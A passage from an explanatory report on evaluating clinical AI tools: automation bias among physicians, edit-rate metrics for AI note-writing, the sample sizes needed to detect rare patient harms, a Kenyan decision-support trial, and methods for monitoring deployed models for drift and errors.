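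The assistant's sources seemed to strongly affect whether physicians kept their own answer. Physicians kept it in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought none of the sources supported the assistant's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the citations weren't randomly assigned. Physicians who were already unsure of their answer may have been more willing to see support in the sources.

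Such rates are easy to misread if the denominator is unclear. In the dermatology study, physicians switched from a right answer to the assistant's wrong one in 35% of the 48 decisions where this could happen, but in 2% of all 736 decisions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology experts, reports automation bias in about 7% of assessments (38 of 560). Those 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so the experts did not necessarily stop 93% of its errors.

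### Can warnings, explanations or a different workflow help?

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), from the group that ran the Pakistani trial, tested a remedy. 72 physicians with AI training received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a red, amber or green light with an accuracy rating averaged across three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without these cues (interval 1.4–13.9).

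The physicians received both cues together, so we can't tell from the trial which one helped. The traffic light also depends on the three models detecting ChatGPT's error. If they make the same mistake, a green light could make a physician less careful.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings made people less likely to take on an AI's bias in a simulated diagnosis task. The task used fictitious diseases and tissue samples so that prior knowledge would not affect the results. Clinicians have prior knowledge that often exposes errors, so warnings could have a quite different effect on a ward.

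The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help clinicians catch AI errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. In another study the paper cites, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although some contained errors. But step-by-step reasoning has helped radiologists notice a model's mistakes, perhaps because it gave them specific claims to check.

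*AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested two workflows, one in which the AI gave the first opinion and one in which it gave the second. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. This is a good reason to use AI, but it doesn't show that either order helps physicians catch more AI errors, because overall accuracy can also rise when physicians adopt more of the AI's good advice.

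### What does an edit rate measure?

All of these trials are small. Companies that sell note-writing tools have far more data, because their software can compare every draft with the note the clinician signs.

Kang and Zhang (2026), in *KnowBench*, propose a measure called effort reduction (ER), which is the share of the AI's draft that the clinician keeps:

ER = retained draft text / all draft text

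Across more than a million signed encounters in 13 specialties, the figure was 97.99%. Counting formatting changes as edits would lower it, but not below 95.7%. Kang and Zhang work for Knowtex, which makes and sells the system they measured.

A figure of 98% could mean that the drafts are excellent or that clinicians sign almost anything. Suppose a share e of the draft text is wrong, and clinicians correct a share c of the wrong text and change nothing else. Then

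ER = 1 − ec

and the wrong text left in the signed note is e(1 − c), as a share of the draft. In this invented example, three very different tools have the same score.

| Draft text that is wrong (e) | Share of it that clinicians correct (c) | Effort reduction | Wrong text left after signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| 4% | 50% | 98% | 2% |
| 20% | 10% | 98% | 18% |

Another million notes would not help, because there would still be one equation with two unknowns. The measure also gives every word the same weight. A doctor who deleted the stopped anticoagulant from a 1,000-word discharge summary might remove five words and lower the score by half a point. Omissions don't affect the score, because text that the clinician adds counts towards a separate measure of completeness.

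Kang and Zhang recognise most of these problems. They write that accepting a draft doesn't make it correct, and they propose measuring review time too, since high retention with almost no review time suggests that clinicians are signing without reading. They say that Knowtex audits a sample of signed notes for accuracy, but they don't publish the audit results or the review times, and they withhold the completeness measure and the share of drafts that clinicians went on to sign. They acknowledge that a reader can't tell whether clinicians kept substantive clinical content or template text they never intended to touch.

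Review time would expose the most careless signing, but a clinician can spend two minutes on a note and still miss an error. A better check is for independent reviewers to compare the draft and the signed note with a recording of the visit. The errors in the draft give e, and the share of them that the clinician corrected before signing gives c.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) carried out the first half of such an audit in *One note in three*. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial note-writing tools. AI models searched the 565 resulting notes for possible errors, and other AI reviewers tried to refute each one. At least one error survived in 31.3% of notes, and a physician on the team agreed with 20 of the 21 surviving errors they checked blind. The result depended heavily on the reviewers' instructions. With the same model and evidence, reviewers confirmed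 9.3% of the possible errors in a sample under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. A hospital would therefore need to judge drafts and signed notes by the same standard for the difference between them to be meaningful.

Counting edits can't replace this audit, because many edits don't correct an AI error. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,000 encounters from a deployed note-writing tool and estimated that more than 45% of edited notes contain at least one change that the AI's input did not support, for example because the clinician knew something that nobody said during the visit. Several of the researchers work for Abridge, which sells such a tool. Other edits probably do correct errors. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians frequently revise details such as names and medication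 doses.

An average also hides differences between clinicians. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, followed 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who volunteered to try a note-writing tool. The average share of words each physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that editing varied more between individual clinicians than between specialties, and that a small group barely edited. A few clinicians who sign everything would hardly change an overall figure of 97.99%, so it would be useful to have the distribution across clinicians, which Kang and Zhang do not report.

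At Davis, physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited. They also rated 356 drafts and found that 5.3% contained an error that risked serious harm if nobody corrected it. If editing were unrelated to whether a draft was wrong, about 1 note in 130 would have a serious error and no edits (0.149 × 0.053 = 0.8%). The real figure could be much lower if physicians mostly left good drafts unedited. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking unedited notes over time as an early sign that physicians are becoming less vigilant.

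### Fatigue, workload and months of good drafts

Vigilance over months is very hard to study in a laboratory. In the two nudge and automation-bias trials, the group exposed to errors saw them in half of its cases, and the message study put errors in 4 of 18 drafts. If a tool instead made one serious error in 200 notes and a doctor signed 20 notes a day, the doctor would meet such an error about once every ten working days. Researchers would need 6,000 notes, or 300 working days, to watch one doctor face 30 of these errors. An experiment that packs several errors into an hour may keep its participants more suspicious than they would be at work.

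Clinicians may come to trust an AI quickly, without months of use. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Because all the radiologists saw the same ten correct suggestions first, the experiment can't separate the effect of those suggestions from the effect of the trust the radiologists already had in AI.

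Workload matters because checking takes attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people are especially likely to skip their own check when they have a lot to think about. Experiments can imitate a heavy workload by setting a deadline. In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not change how often automation bias occurred (about 7%), but it made the resulting errors larger. However, a deadline in a short session poorly reproduces the tenth hour of a shift, with interruptions and a full waiting room.

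Laboratory conditions can also make clinicians look worse at catching AI errors than they are. Participants working from a written case can't examine the patient, ask a nurse or wait for another test, and they know that a wrong answer will hurt nobody. The interception rate in real care could therefore be higher or lower than in an experiment.

The Kenyan review avoids much of this problem because the officers were treating real patients and had been given the tool by February. But 115 harmful recommendations, spread over 16 clinics and three months, are too few to show whether officers caught fewer of them at the end of a shift or as they got used to the tool. A hospital could look for such a decline by repeating the audit of drafts and signed notes every few months. If 5.3% of drafts contained a serious error, as at Davis, each audit would need about 1,900 drafts to find 100 with such an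 error, and would still measure the interception rate only to within about ten percentage points.

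## How many patients does it take to measure a rare serious harm?

An audit of about 1,900 drafts can show how often clinicians miss a serious AI error. Measuring how often such errors injure patients takes far more cases, because most of the errors injure nobody. If a tool seriously harms 1 patient in 10,000, a hospital that uses it on 5,000 patients has a 61% chance of seeing no such harm.

### What can a clean record rule out?

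Suppose a hospital uses a tool on n patients and it harms none of them. If each patient has the same independent chance p of harm, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which a record this clean would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the resulting bound of 3/n the rule of three. Ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 or higher therefore takes about 30,000 patients without an event. If one event occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the hospital needs about 47,000 patients.

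In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. The same arithmetic applies to tests of AI models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 prompts without a harmful response.

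The rule assumes that somebody would have noticed the harm. If follow-up finds only half of all injuries, the hospital needs 60,000 patients instead of 30,000.

It also averages over everyone counted, which can hide the risk from a situational deviation. In the invented anticoagulant case, one discharged patient in 50 had stopped the drug. A record of 30,000 discharges without a harm would include only about 600 such patients, so the upper bound on their risk would be 1 in 200. Ruling out the assumed risk of 1 in 2,000 would take 6,000 of these patients, or about 300,000 discharges.

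### Comparing two rates

The rule of three works only if investigators can tell which injuries the AI caused. Often they can't, because patients bleed, deteriorate and die for many other reasons. They then have to compare the rate of injury with and without the AI. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the usual formula for the number of patients in each arm, before any allowance for clustering:

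m = (z₁ + z₂)² × [P₁(1 − P₁) + P₂(1 − P₂)] / (P₁ − P₂)²

P₁ is the rate without the AI and P₂ the rate with it. By convention, z₁ is 1.96, which accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. To detect a rise from 1 to 2 injuries per 1,000 patients:

m = 7.85 × (0.000999 + 0.001996) / 0.001² ≈ 23,500

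The whole trial would need about 47,000 patients, and its result would depend on about 70 injuries. Other differences can take many more patients.

| Injuries per 1,000 without AI | With AI | Patients per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 23,500 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 78,000 |
| 10 | 11 | 163,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 235,000 |

In both the first and third rows, the AI injures one extra patient per 1,000. The third row needs seven times as many patients because the extra injuries are harder to distinguish from the larger number that would have happened anyway. An AI that causes a common type of injury is therefore harder to detect than one that causes an unusual type.

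### Why randomising clinicians takes more patients

The formula assumes that researchers randomise individual patients, but this is often impractical with decision support, because clinicians learn from it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to Penda Health's clinics in Kenya. Among clinicians who could see the AI's advice, the share of visits that began with a serious alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. If the same clinician had treated some patients with the tool and some without it, the patients treated without it would also have benefited from this learning.

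Researchers therefore often randomise clinicians, so that all of a clinician's patients are in the same arm. Those patients tend to have similar outcomes, because the same person treated them, so each extra patient adds less information. To compensate, researchers multiply the sample size by the design effect:

DE = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

Here k is the number of patients per clinician, and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clinicians. The planners of a later trial at Penda assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies a ρ of only 0.0056. With the same design effect, each arm would need about 35,000 patients instead of 23,500, treated by about 390 clinicians.

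Each additional patient per clinician adds less information, as *How to design efficient cluster randomised trials* (2017) points out. If ρ is 0.0056, one clinician's patients can provide at most as much information as about 178 independent patients (1/ρ). A trial with 50 clinicians per arm could therefore never match 23,500 independent patients per arm, however long it ran, because that would take more than 130 clinicians per arm. These numbers are only a rough guide, since ρ may be smaller for a rarer outcome.

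### The Kenyan trial

The same research group that reviewed the safety of Penda's earlier tool ran this later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The trial tested a new version that automatically checks the officer's notes during the visit. A green signal means no concerns, yellow a minor issue, and red a critical one. Officers could ignore any of its advice.

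The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The statistician randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned hospital or emergency care, a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription and death. Research assistants telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, and two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians independently judged each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

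The planners expected a failure rate of 2% and wanted to be able to detect a fall to 1%. They weren't trying to measure rare harms.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |
| Hospitalisation or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30–1.94) |
| Correct antibiotic use in patients with fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) | 0.86 (0.48–1.55) |
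| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 0.85 (0.67–1.08) |
| Classed as at risk of diabetes | 1,447 of 2,904 (50%) | 1,578 of 2,896 (54%) | 0.88 (0.78–0.98) |

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and an odds ratio below 1 means the event was less likely with the AI. For rare events, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two rates. Only the difference in diabetes risk is clearly larger than chance would explain, and it is hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that officers with the tool had recognised some of these patients as already diabetic. There was also no clear difference in malaria prescriptions, childhood malnutrition or patient satisfaction.

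The notes did improve. The panel reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were about 1.7 times as high with the AI as without it. The AI cost four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was 15 cents per patient lower.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, 31 as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 as unsafe and inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's response justified in only 284. This review gives a reasonably precise rate of potentially harmful advice among red alerts (4.2%, interval about 3% to 5%), but it can't show how often the tool gave a green signal to a dangerous plan.

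### Why do the crude and adjusted results disagree?

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives failure rates from the same trial of 2.2% with the AI and 2.0% without it. The 23% decrease corresponds to the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, which favours the AI, while the raw counts give an odds ratio of 1.08, slightly unfavourable to it.

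The likely reason is that the two arms had very different mixes of clinics. The numbers of officers were almost equal, but at the Kawangware clinic 329 patients were in the AI arm and 24 in the control arm. At Pipeline it was 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are sicker, or more likely to come back, the raw comparison partly compares clinics. In this invented example, the AI reduces failures by a quarter at both clinics:

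| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics | 99 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

The AI looks worse overall because most of its patients were at the clinic with sicker patients. The trial's statistical model allowed for differences between clinics and between officers. It also gave less weight to each additional patient of the same officer, so a busy officer with many failures had less influence on the result. The estimated effect favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, which is consistent with this explanation.

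The adjusted result is therefore the better guide, but it depends more on the statistical model. There were only 196 failures, about 12 per clinic, and the interval includes an odds ratio of 1. The trial doesn't establish that the tool reduced failures, and the higher raw rate is poor evidence that it increased them. Korom and colleagues' study had less of this problem because Penda divided the officers within each clinic. In that study, adjustment barely changed the reduction in diagnostic errors, from 16.0% to 16.8%.

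### How much harm could the trial exclude?

There were 33 serious adverse events during the trial: 27 hospitalisations and six deaths. Independent reviewers found that the tool had caused none of them. The paper's abstract concludes that AI assistance "was safe", and the University of Birmingham's announcement also calls the tool safe.

Suppose the reviewers were right about every event. With no serious harm from the tool among 4,693 patients, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of serious harm of about 1 in 1,560. Applying the planned design effect of 1.5 raises the bound to about 1 in 1,040. Korom and colleagues report that Penda handles 400,000 visits a year. If the tool caused serious harm in 1 visit in 10,000, that would be about 40 cases a year, and a trial of this size would have had about a 63% chance of including none.

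The bound also depends on the reviewers recognising any harm from the tool, which is fairly easy when an officer follows a bad suggestion but much harder when a green signal reassures an officer who would otherwise have looked again. Comparing the two arms avoids this problem but gives a much weaker bound. The upper end of the interval for hospitalisation or death is an odds ratio of 1.94, which would raise the rate from about 3.7 to 7.1 per 1,000. The comparison therefore can't rule out serious harm to about 1 extra patient in 290.

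Several features of the trial could also have masked harm. Officers in the two arms worked in the same clinics and could share what they had learned, and a configuration error briefly gave some control officers the tool. The researchers note that sharing between officers would make a benefit look smaller, but it would also make a harm look smaller. The trial also excluded patients who needed immediate emergency care, for whom a wrong suggestion might be most dangerous. Because officers seldom followed red alerts completely, the results may not apply to a hospital that presses its staff to follow them.

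The full paper is more careful than its abstract. It says that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms and that finding no difference is not evidence of equal safety. "No sign of serious harm at rates above about 1 in 1,000" would have been a fairer summary than "safe", though even this wording relies on the reviewers' judgement.

Detecting a fall from 4 to 3 hospitalisations or deaths per 1,000 patients would take about 55,000 patients per arm, before allowing for clustering. Showing that the tool adds no more than one hospitalisation or death per 1,000 would take about as many. Simulations by two independent academics suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients, and Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, put the number at about 139,000 in the NPR article. The researchers did not extend the trial.

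### Can researchers manage with fewer patients?

One option is to measure a surrogate, an intermediate outcome that is more common than injury, such as an error in the treatment plan. In Korom and colleagues' study, physicians reviewed notes from a sample of visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers with the tool. The share of patients who still felt unwell a week later was 3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without it. This difference could be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call.

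This approach works only if fewer errors on paper mean proportionally fewer injuries. The Kenyan trial casts some doubt on this, because the notes were clearly better but patients' outcomes were not. Officers could also copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so the panel may partly have been rating the AI's writing. Patients' own reports can also mislead. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients given inappropriate medication went elsewhere for care, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate medication. Perhaps patients were more satisfied when they got the drug they wanted.

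*Why Economic Analysis of Health System Improvement Interventions Matters* suggests modelling how the quality of care affects health, and including the uncertainty about that effect in the final estimate. In their Nigerian study, Abaluck and colleagues asked physicians to estimate how much healthy life the patient would lose under each care plan. The average loss under the original plans was 1,018 hours. The model's advice reduced this by 147 hours, but the standard error was 353, so the true effect could easily be zero or harmful. Although errors are common, a few very bad plans can dominate a total like this, so weighting errors by severity brings back much of the difficulty of measuring rare harms.

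Researchers can also enrich the sample, which means studying patients who are more likely to come to harm. Detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 injuries per 1,000 takes 23,500 patients per arm, but in a group with ten times the risk, detecting a doubling from 10 to 20 per 1,000 takes only about 2,300. This also assumes that the researchers know which patients are at higher risk. A situational deviation that nobody has thought of may occur only outside the chosen group.

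Using the AI's own alerts to choose the group can also bias the comparison. In Korom and colleagues' study, treatment errors were 18.0% lower with the tool in visits with a red alert for treatment, and 12.7% lower overall. The tool ran invisibly for the control group, so the researchers could identify visits there that triggered the same alert. But officers who could see the alerts learned to avoid red ones, so their visits that still triggered one may have been harder cases. Selecting patients by something known before the visit, such as age or current medication, would avoid this bias.

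Pooling results from several hospitals is the most direct way to reach 30,000 patients. Ten hospitals with 3,000 patients each would be enough if they used the same system, counted harm in the same way, and had risks that were reasonable to treat as similar. If the tool is dangerous at only one of the ten, perhaps because of how that hospital stores medication lists, seeing no harm among its 3,000 patients rules out only rates of 1 in 1,000 or higher there.

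The Kenyan study estimated how much the tool's effect varied between clinics. The pooled odds ratio was 0.76, and the between-clinic standard deviation was 0.22 on a logarithmic scale, which would put the odds ratios at most clinics between about 0.5 and 1.2. The paper describes this variation as low, but the interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.01 to 0.67. At 0.67, the range would be about 0.2 to 2.8, so the tool could be quite helpful at one clinic and harmful at another. All 16 clinics also belonged to one urban network with the same record system, so even a precise pooled result might not apply to a rural public hospital.

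### Multiplying the steps of a chain

A hospital could also measure each step of a cascade separately and multiply the rates, as in the anticoagulant example (5% × 40% × 25% × 10% = 1 in 2,000). Suppose it measured each of the four rates on 400 cases. For a rate p measured on n cases, the squared relative error is about (1 − p)/(np), and these add up along the chain:

0.0475 + 0.0038 + 0.0075 + 0.0225 = 0.081

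The square root is 0.285, which gives a 95% interval from about 1 in 3,500 to 1 in 1,140. Counting bleeds directly would give similar precision after about 12 bleeds, or roughly 25,000 patients, whereas the chain seems to require only 1,600 cases.

However, a hospital would have to follow 80,000 patients at these rates to find 400 whose doctor had renewed the drug because of a wrong summary. Multiplying the rates therefore reduces the number of patients needed only if the evidence for the later steps comes from other sources. Researchers could plant errors in test summaries to see how many doctors sign them, and use older studies of anticoagulants to estimate the risk of a bleed. They would then have to assume that doctors behave the same way in a test as on a ward, and that the patients in the older studies were similar. Each rate must still be conditional on the earlier steps, and the product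 still covers only the routes to harm that the researchers included.

If two independent checks each let no errors through in 300 tests, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1% on each check's miss rate, and multiplying the bounds gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both miss an error. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining bounds in this way gives an answer more pessimistic than 95% confidence requires. Together, the 600 tests would support a bound of about 1 in 40,000. But if the checks tend to miss the same errors, even 1 in 10,000 could be too optimistic.

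### When the model changes

These calculations assume that p stays constant while the patients accumulate. The Kenyan trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and its results appeared in June 2026. The paper describes them as a benchmark for their time rather than a fixed estimate. Penda's tool can switch models easily because it uses a general model with written instructions. Those instructions set the threshold for a red alert, so editing them could change the risk even if the model stays the same.

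If a hospital treats 10,000 patients between updates and restarts its count after each one, it can never exclude a harm rarer than about 1 in 3,300. Penda could reach 30,000 visits in about four weeks, but it would also have to find out what happened to those patients.

Restarting the patient count from zero may be too strict after a small change. But counting all the patients from the previous version is only justified if the new version is no more dangerous in any situation that matters. A better average benchmark score doesn't establish this, since an update can fix many common errors and introduce a rare one.

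Measuring each step separately is useful here, because an update doesn't affect every step. In the anticoagulant case, a new model could change how often the summary lists the stopped drug, and the hospital could measure this again on old records. The new model could also change how often doctors sign a summary that contains the mistake, which the hospital would have to measure again in use. The chance that a patient who takes the drug has another bleed would stay the same, so the hospital could keep its evidence for that step.

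## Which failures can automatic monitoring detect after deployment?

Error rates measured before launch go out of date as patients, record systems and models change. Automatic monitoring software looks for such changes while a system is in use. It is good at detecting when a data feed has stopped, a hospital is seeing different patients, or predictions have become less accurate. It is much worse at detecting a fault that was there from the start, because nothing changes. If the summary tool in the anticoagulant example listed 5% of stopped drugs as current from its first day, a chart of its performance would stay flat.

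Many hospitals do little monitoring. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after deployment in 2024, but most of those did not check continuously for drift. In an interview for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a clinical informatician recalled that about five years earlier nobody was monitoring anything, so the team started with yearly checks.

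Stanford Health Care has a more systematic approach, which *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) divides into three parts. Integrity monitoring checks that the system is running and that changes to other software haven't broken it. Performance monitoring checks that its output is still accurate, and impact monitoring checks that it still benefits clinicians and patients. For each system, a written plan states what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes and what they should do. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the framework, describes an impact review of a model for artery disease. Measures of how staff were using the model fell short of their targets, and a workflow change then increased the number of patients assessed.

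The main kinds of check differ in how soon they can give a warning.

| Check | What it needs | Typical delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the data arrive complete? | The data feed | Minutes to a day | Complete data that are wrong |
| Have the inputs changed? | A sample of earlier inputs | Days to weeks | A change in what the same inputs mean |
| Is the model still accurate? | Confirmed outcomes | Weeks to months | Declines in groups nobody examines separately |
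| Are patients doing better? | Outcomes with and without the system | Months to years | Which part of the system made the difference |

### Missing data and changed inputs

The simplest automatic checks count the data a model receives. Suppose a laboratory renames its lactate test and a sepsis model stops receiving the results. Many models replace a missing value with a typical one, so the scores still look normal. If lactate is usually missing for 40% of patients, the chance that it is missing for ten unrelated patients in a row is about 1 in 10,000 (0.4¹⁰). A program that counts missing values could therefore raise an alarm the same morning.

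Software should also check each patient's values, because one bad input can be dangerous even if the averages look normal. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) calls this a hard failure and gives the example of an extreme laboratory result that leads to a confident but wrong prediction. The outdated medication list in the anticoagulant case would pass most checks of this kind, since it belongs to the right patient and has no blanks. The software might catch it if someone had added a check of the list's date.

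Data can also arrive intact but come from different patients. Let X be the model's inputs and Y the outcome it predicts. Three kinds of change can make a model less accurate:

- In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. For example, a hospital starts to admit younger patients.
- In label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) does not. For example, flu becomes more common in winter but looks the same in each patient.
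- In concept drift, P(Y | X) changes. For example, a new treatment makes the same test results less dangerous.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common way to check whether a model's inputs have changed. For each value of an input, it compares the shares of old and new patients at or below that value, then takes the largest gap. With 1,000 patients in each sample, a gap of more than about 6 percentage points is statistically significant at the 5% level. With 100,000 in each, a gap of about 0.6 points is enough. A large hospital will therefore find many statistically significant changes that are too small to matter.

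Testing many inputs also produces false alarms. If a program tests 34 independent inputs at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it has an 83% chance of flagging at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by 34, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5% but makes real changes harder to detect.

An alternative is to set a threshold for the size of the change. The population stability index divides patients into groups and compares each group's old share, e, with its new share, a:

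PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

*Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* suggests an alert when the index exceeds 0.25, but some dangerous changes are much too small to trigger it. For example, if half of a hospital's patients were over 65, that share would have to fall to about a quarter to trigger the alert.

Images have no simple columns to compare, so the methods described in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* compare scanner settings, the model's predicted probabilities and compressed representations of the images.

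Input tests are fast because they don't have to wait for outcomes, but they can't detect pure concept drift, since the input distribution P(X) stays the same. They can also raise an alarm when the model is working well. For example, a hospital that opens a maternity ward will see different patients, but the model may be just as accurate for them.

### Checking a brain scan with five other models

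Another way to look for errors without waiting for outcomes is to compare the AI's answers with those of other models. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) compared an FDA-cleared product that looks for bleeding in brain scans with five other models trained for the same task. Each model analyzed every scan separately. The more of them agree with the product, the more confident the radiologist can be in its answer. The method doesn't need access to the product's internal workings, which vendors seldom provide.

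The results for 2,919 scans were as follows.

| | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the product | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Disagreement among the models was a useful warning, but 138 of the product's 592 errors (23%) occurred despite full agreement. Most of these errors involved very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeding. The reported accuracy figures imply that the product missed a real bleed in 117 of the 138. Although the six models were separate, they failed on some of the same scans.

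To limit the number of warnings, Fang and colleagues required at least three of the five models to disagree with the product when it reported a bleed, and all five when it reported no bleed. The value of these warnings depended on how common bleeding was. The gains below are relative to the product's accuracy alone and assume that radiologists correct the errors they are warned about.

| Patients with a bleed | Gain when product reports a bleed | False alarms | Gain when product reports no bleed | False alarms |
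|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

In a clinic where bleeds are rare, warnings about negative results would mostly waste radiologists' time. The monitor also needs many labelled scans for training (Fang and colleagues used up to 18,370). Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) report in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* that it performed differently across gender, age and racial groups. Fang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a hospital could also track the average level of agreement over time. A sudden fall might mean that a new scanner was causing problems.

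### Monitoring language models by capability

Input tests are based on the assumption that a model was trained on data from a known group of patients and becomes less reliable as new patients differ from that group. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, argue that this assumption fails for language models, which are trained on huge and often undisclosed collections of text. Their performance may change when someone edits the prompt, medical knowledge advances, or the vendor updates the model without telling the hospital.

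One hospital may also use the same model for dozens of tasks. Kellogg and colleagues propose grouping these tasks by the capability they rely on, such as summarising or translating, and looking for failures across each group. In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model for hospital-stay summaries, visit notes and discharge instructions. The model occasionally leaves out information in each task, but too rarely to attract attention. Only the combined reports show that omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length, so the hospital shortens the inputs for all three tasks.

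Pooling error counts across tasks can make a problem easier to detect. Suppose reviewers check 300 outputs from each of three tasks every month and normally find three omissions per task. One month they find six in each. For a single task, six or more would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a problem. Across all three tasks, where nine omissions are normal, 18 or more would occur by chance only about 0.5% of the time.

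Pooling can also hide a problem. If discharge instructions had nine omissions and the other two tasks had three each, the instructions alone would give clear evidence of a problem (0.4%), but the total of 15 would be much weaker evidence (4%). A hospital should therefore check each important task as well as the pooled figures. Kellogg and colleagues expect that very high-risk uses will still need their own monitoring.

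They suggest having AI judges screen outputs frequently and people review the cases the judges flag. But Fox and colleagues found that AI judges are poor at noticing omissions, and people who see only flagged cases won't see what the judges missed, so reviewers would also need a random sample of unflagged outputs.

Rerunning a fixed set of cases every day could quickly reveal an unannounced update. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4, now an old model, changed 25.5% of its answers to a radiology exam when researchers repeated the questions months later. Some of those changes may have been random variation, so a hospital would also need to know how often answers change when it repeats its cases on the same day.

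### Tracking accuracy against outcomes

The most direct check compares predictions with what happened to patients. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, want hospitals to treat this as a formal test with a known rate of false alarms. If M₀ is the model's performance before deployment, M₁ its performance now and τ the largest acceptable drop, the test asks whether the data rule out

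M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

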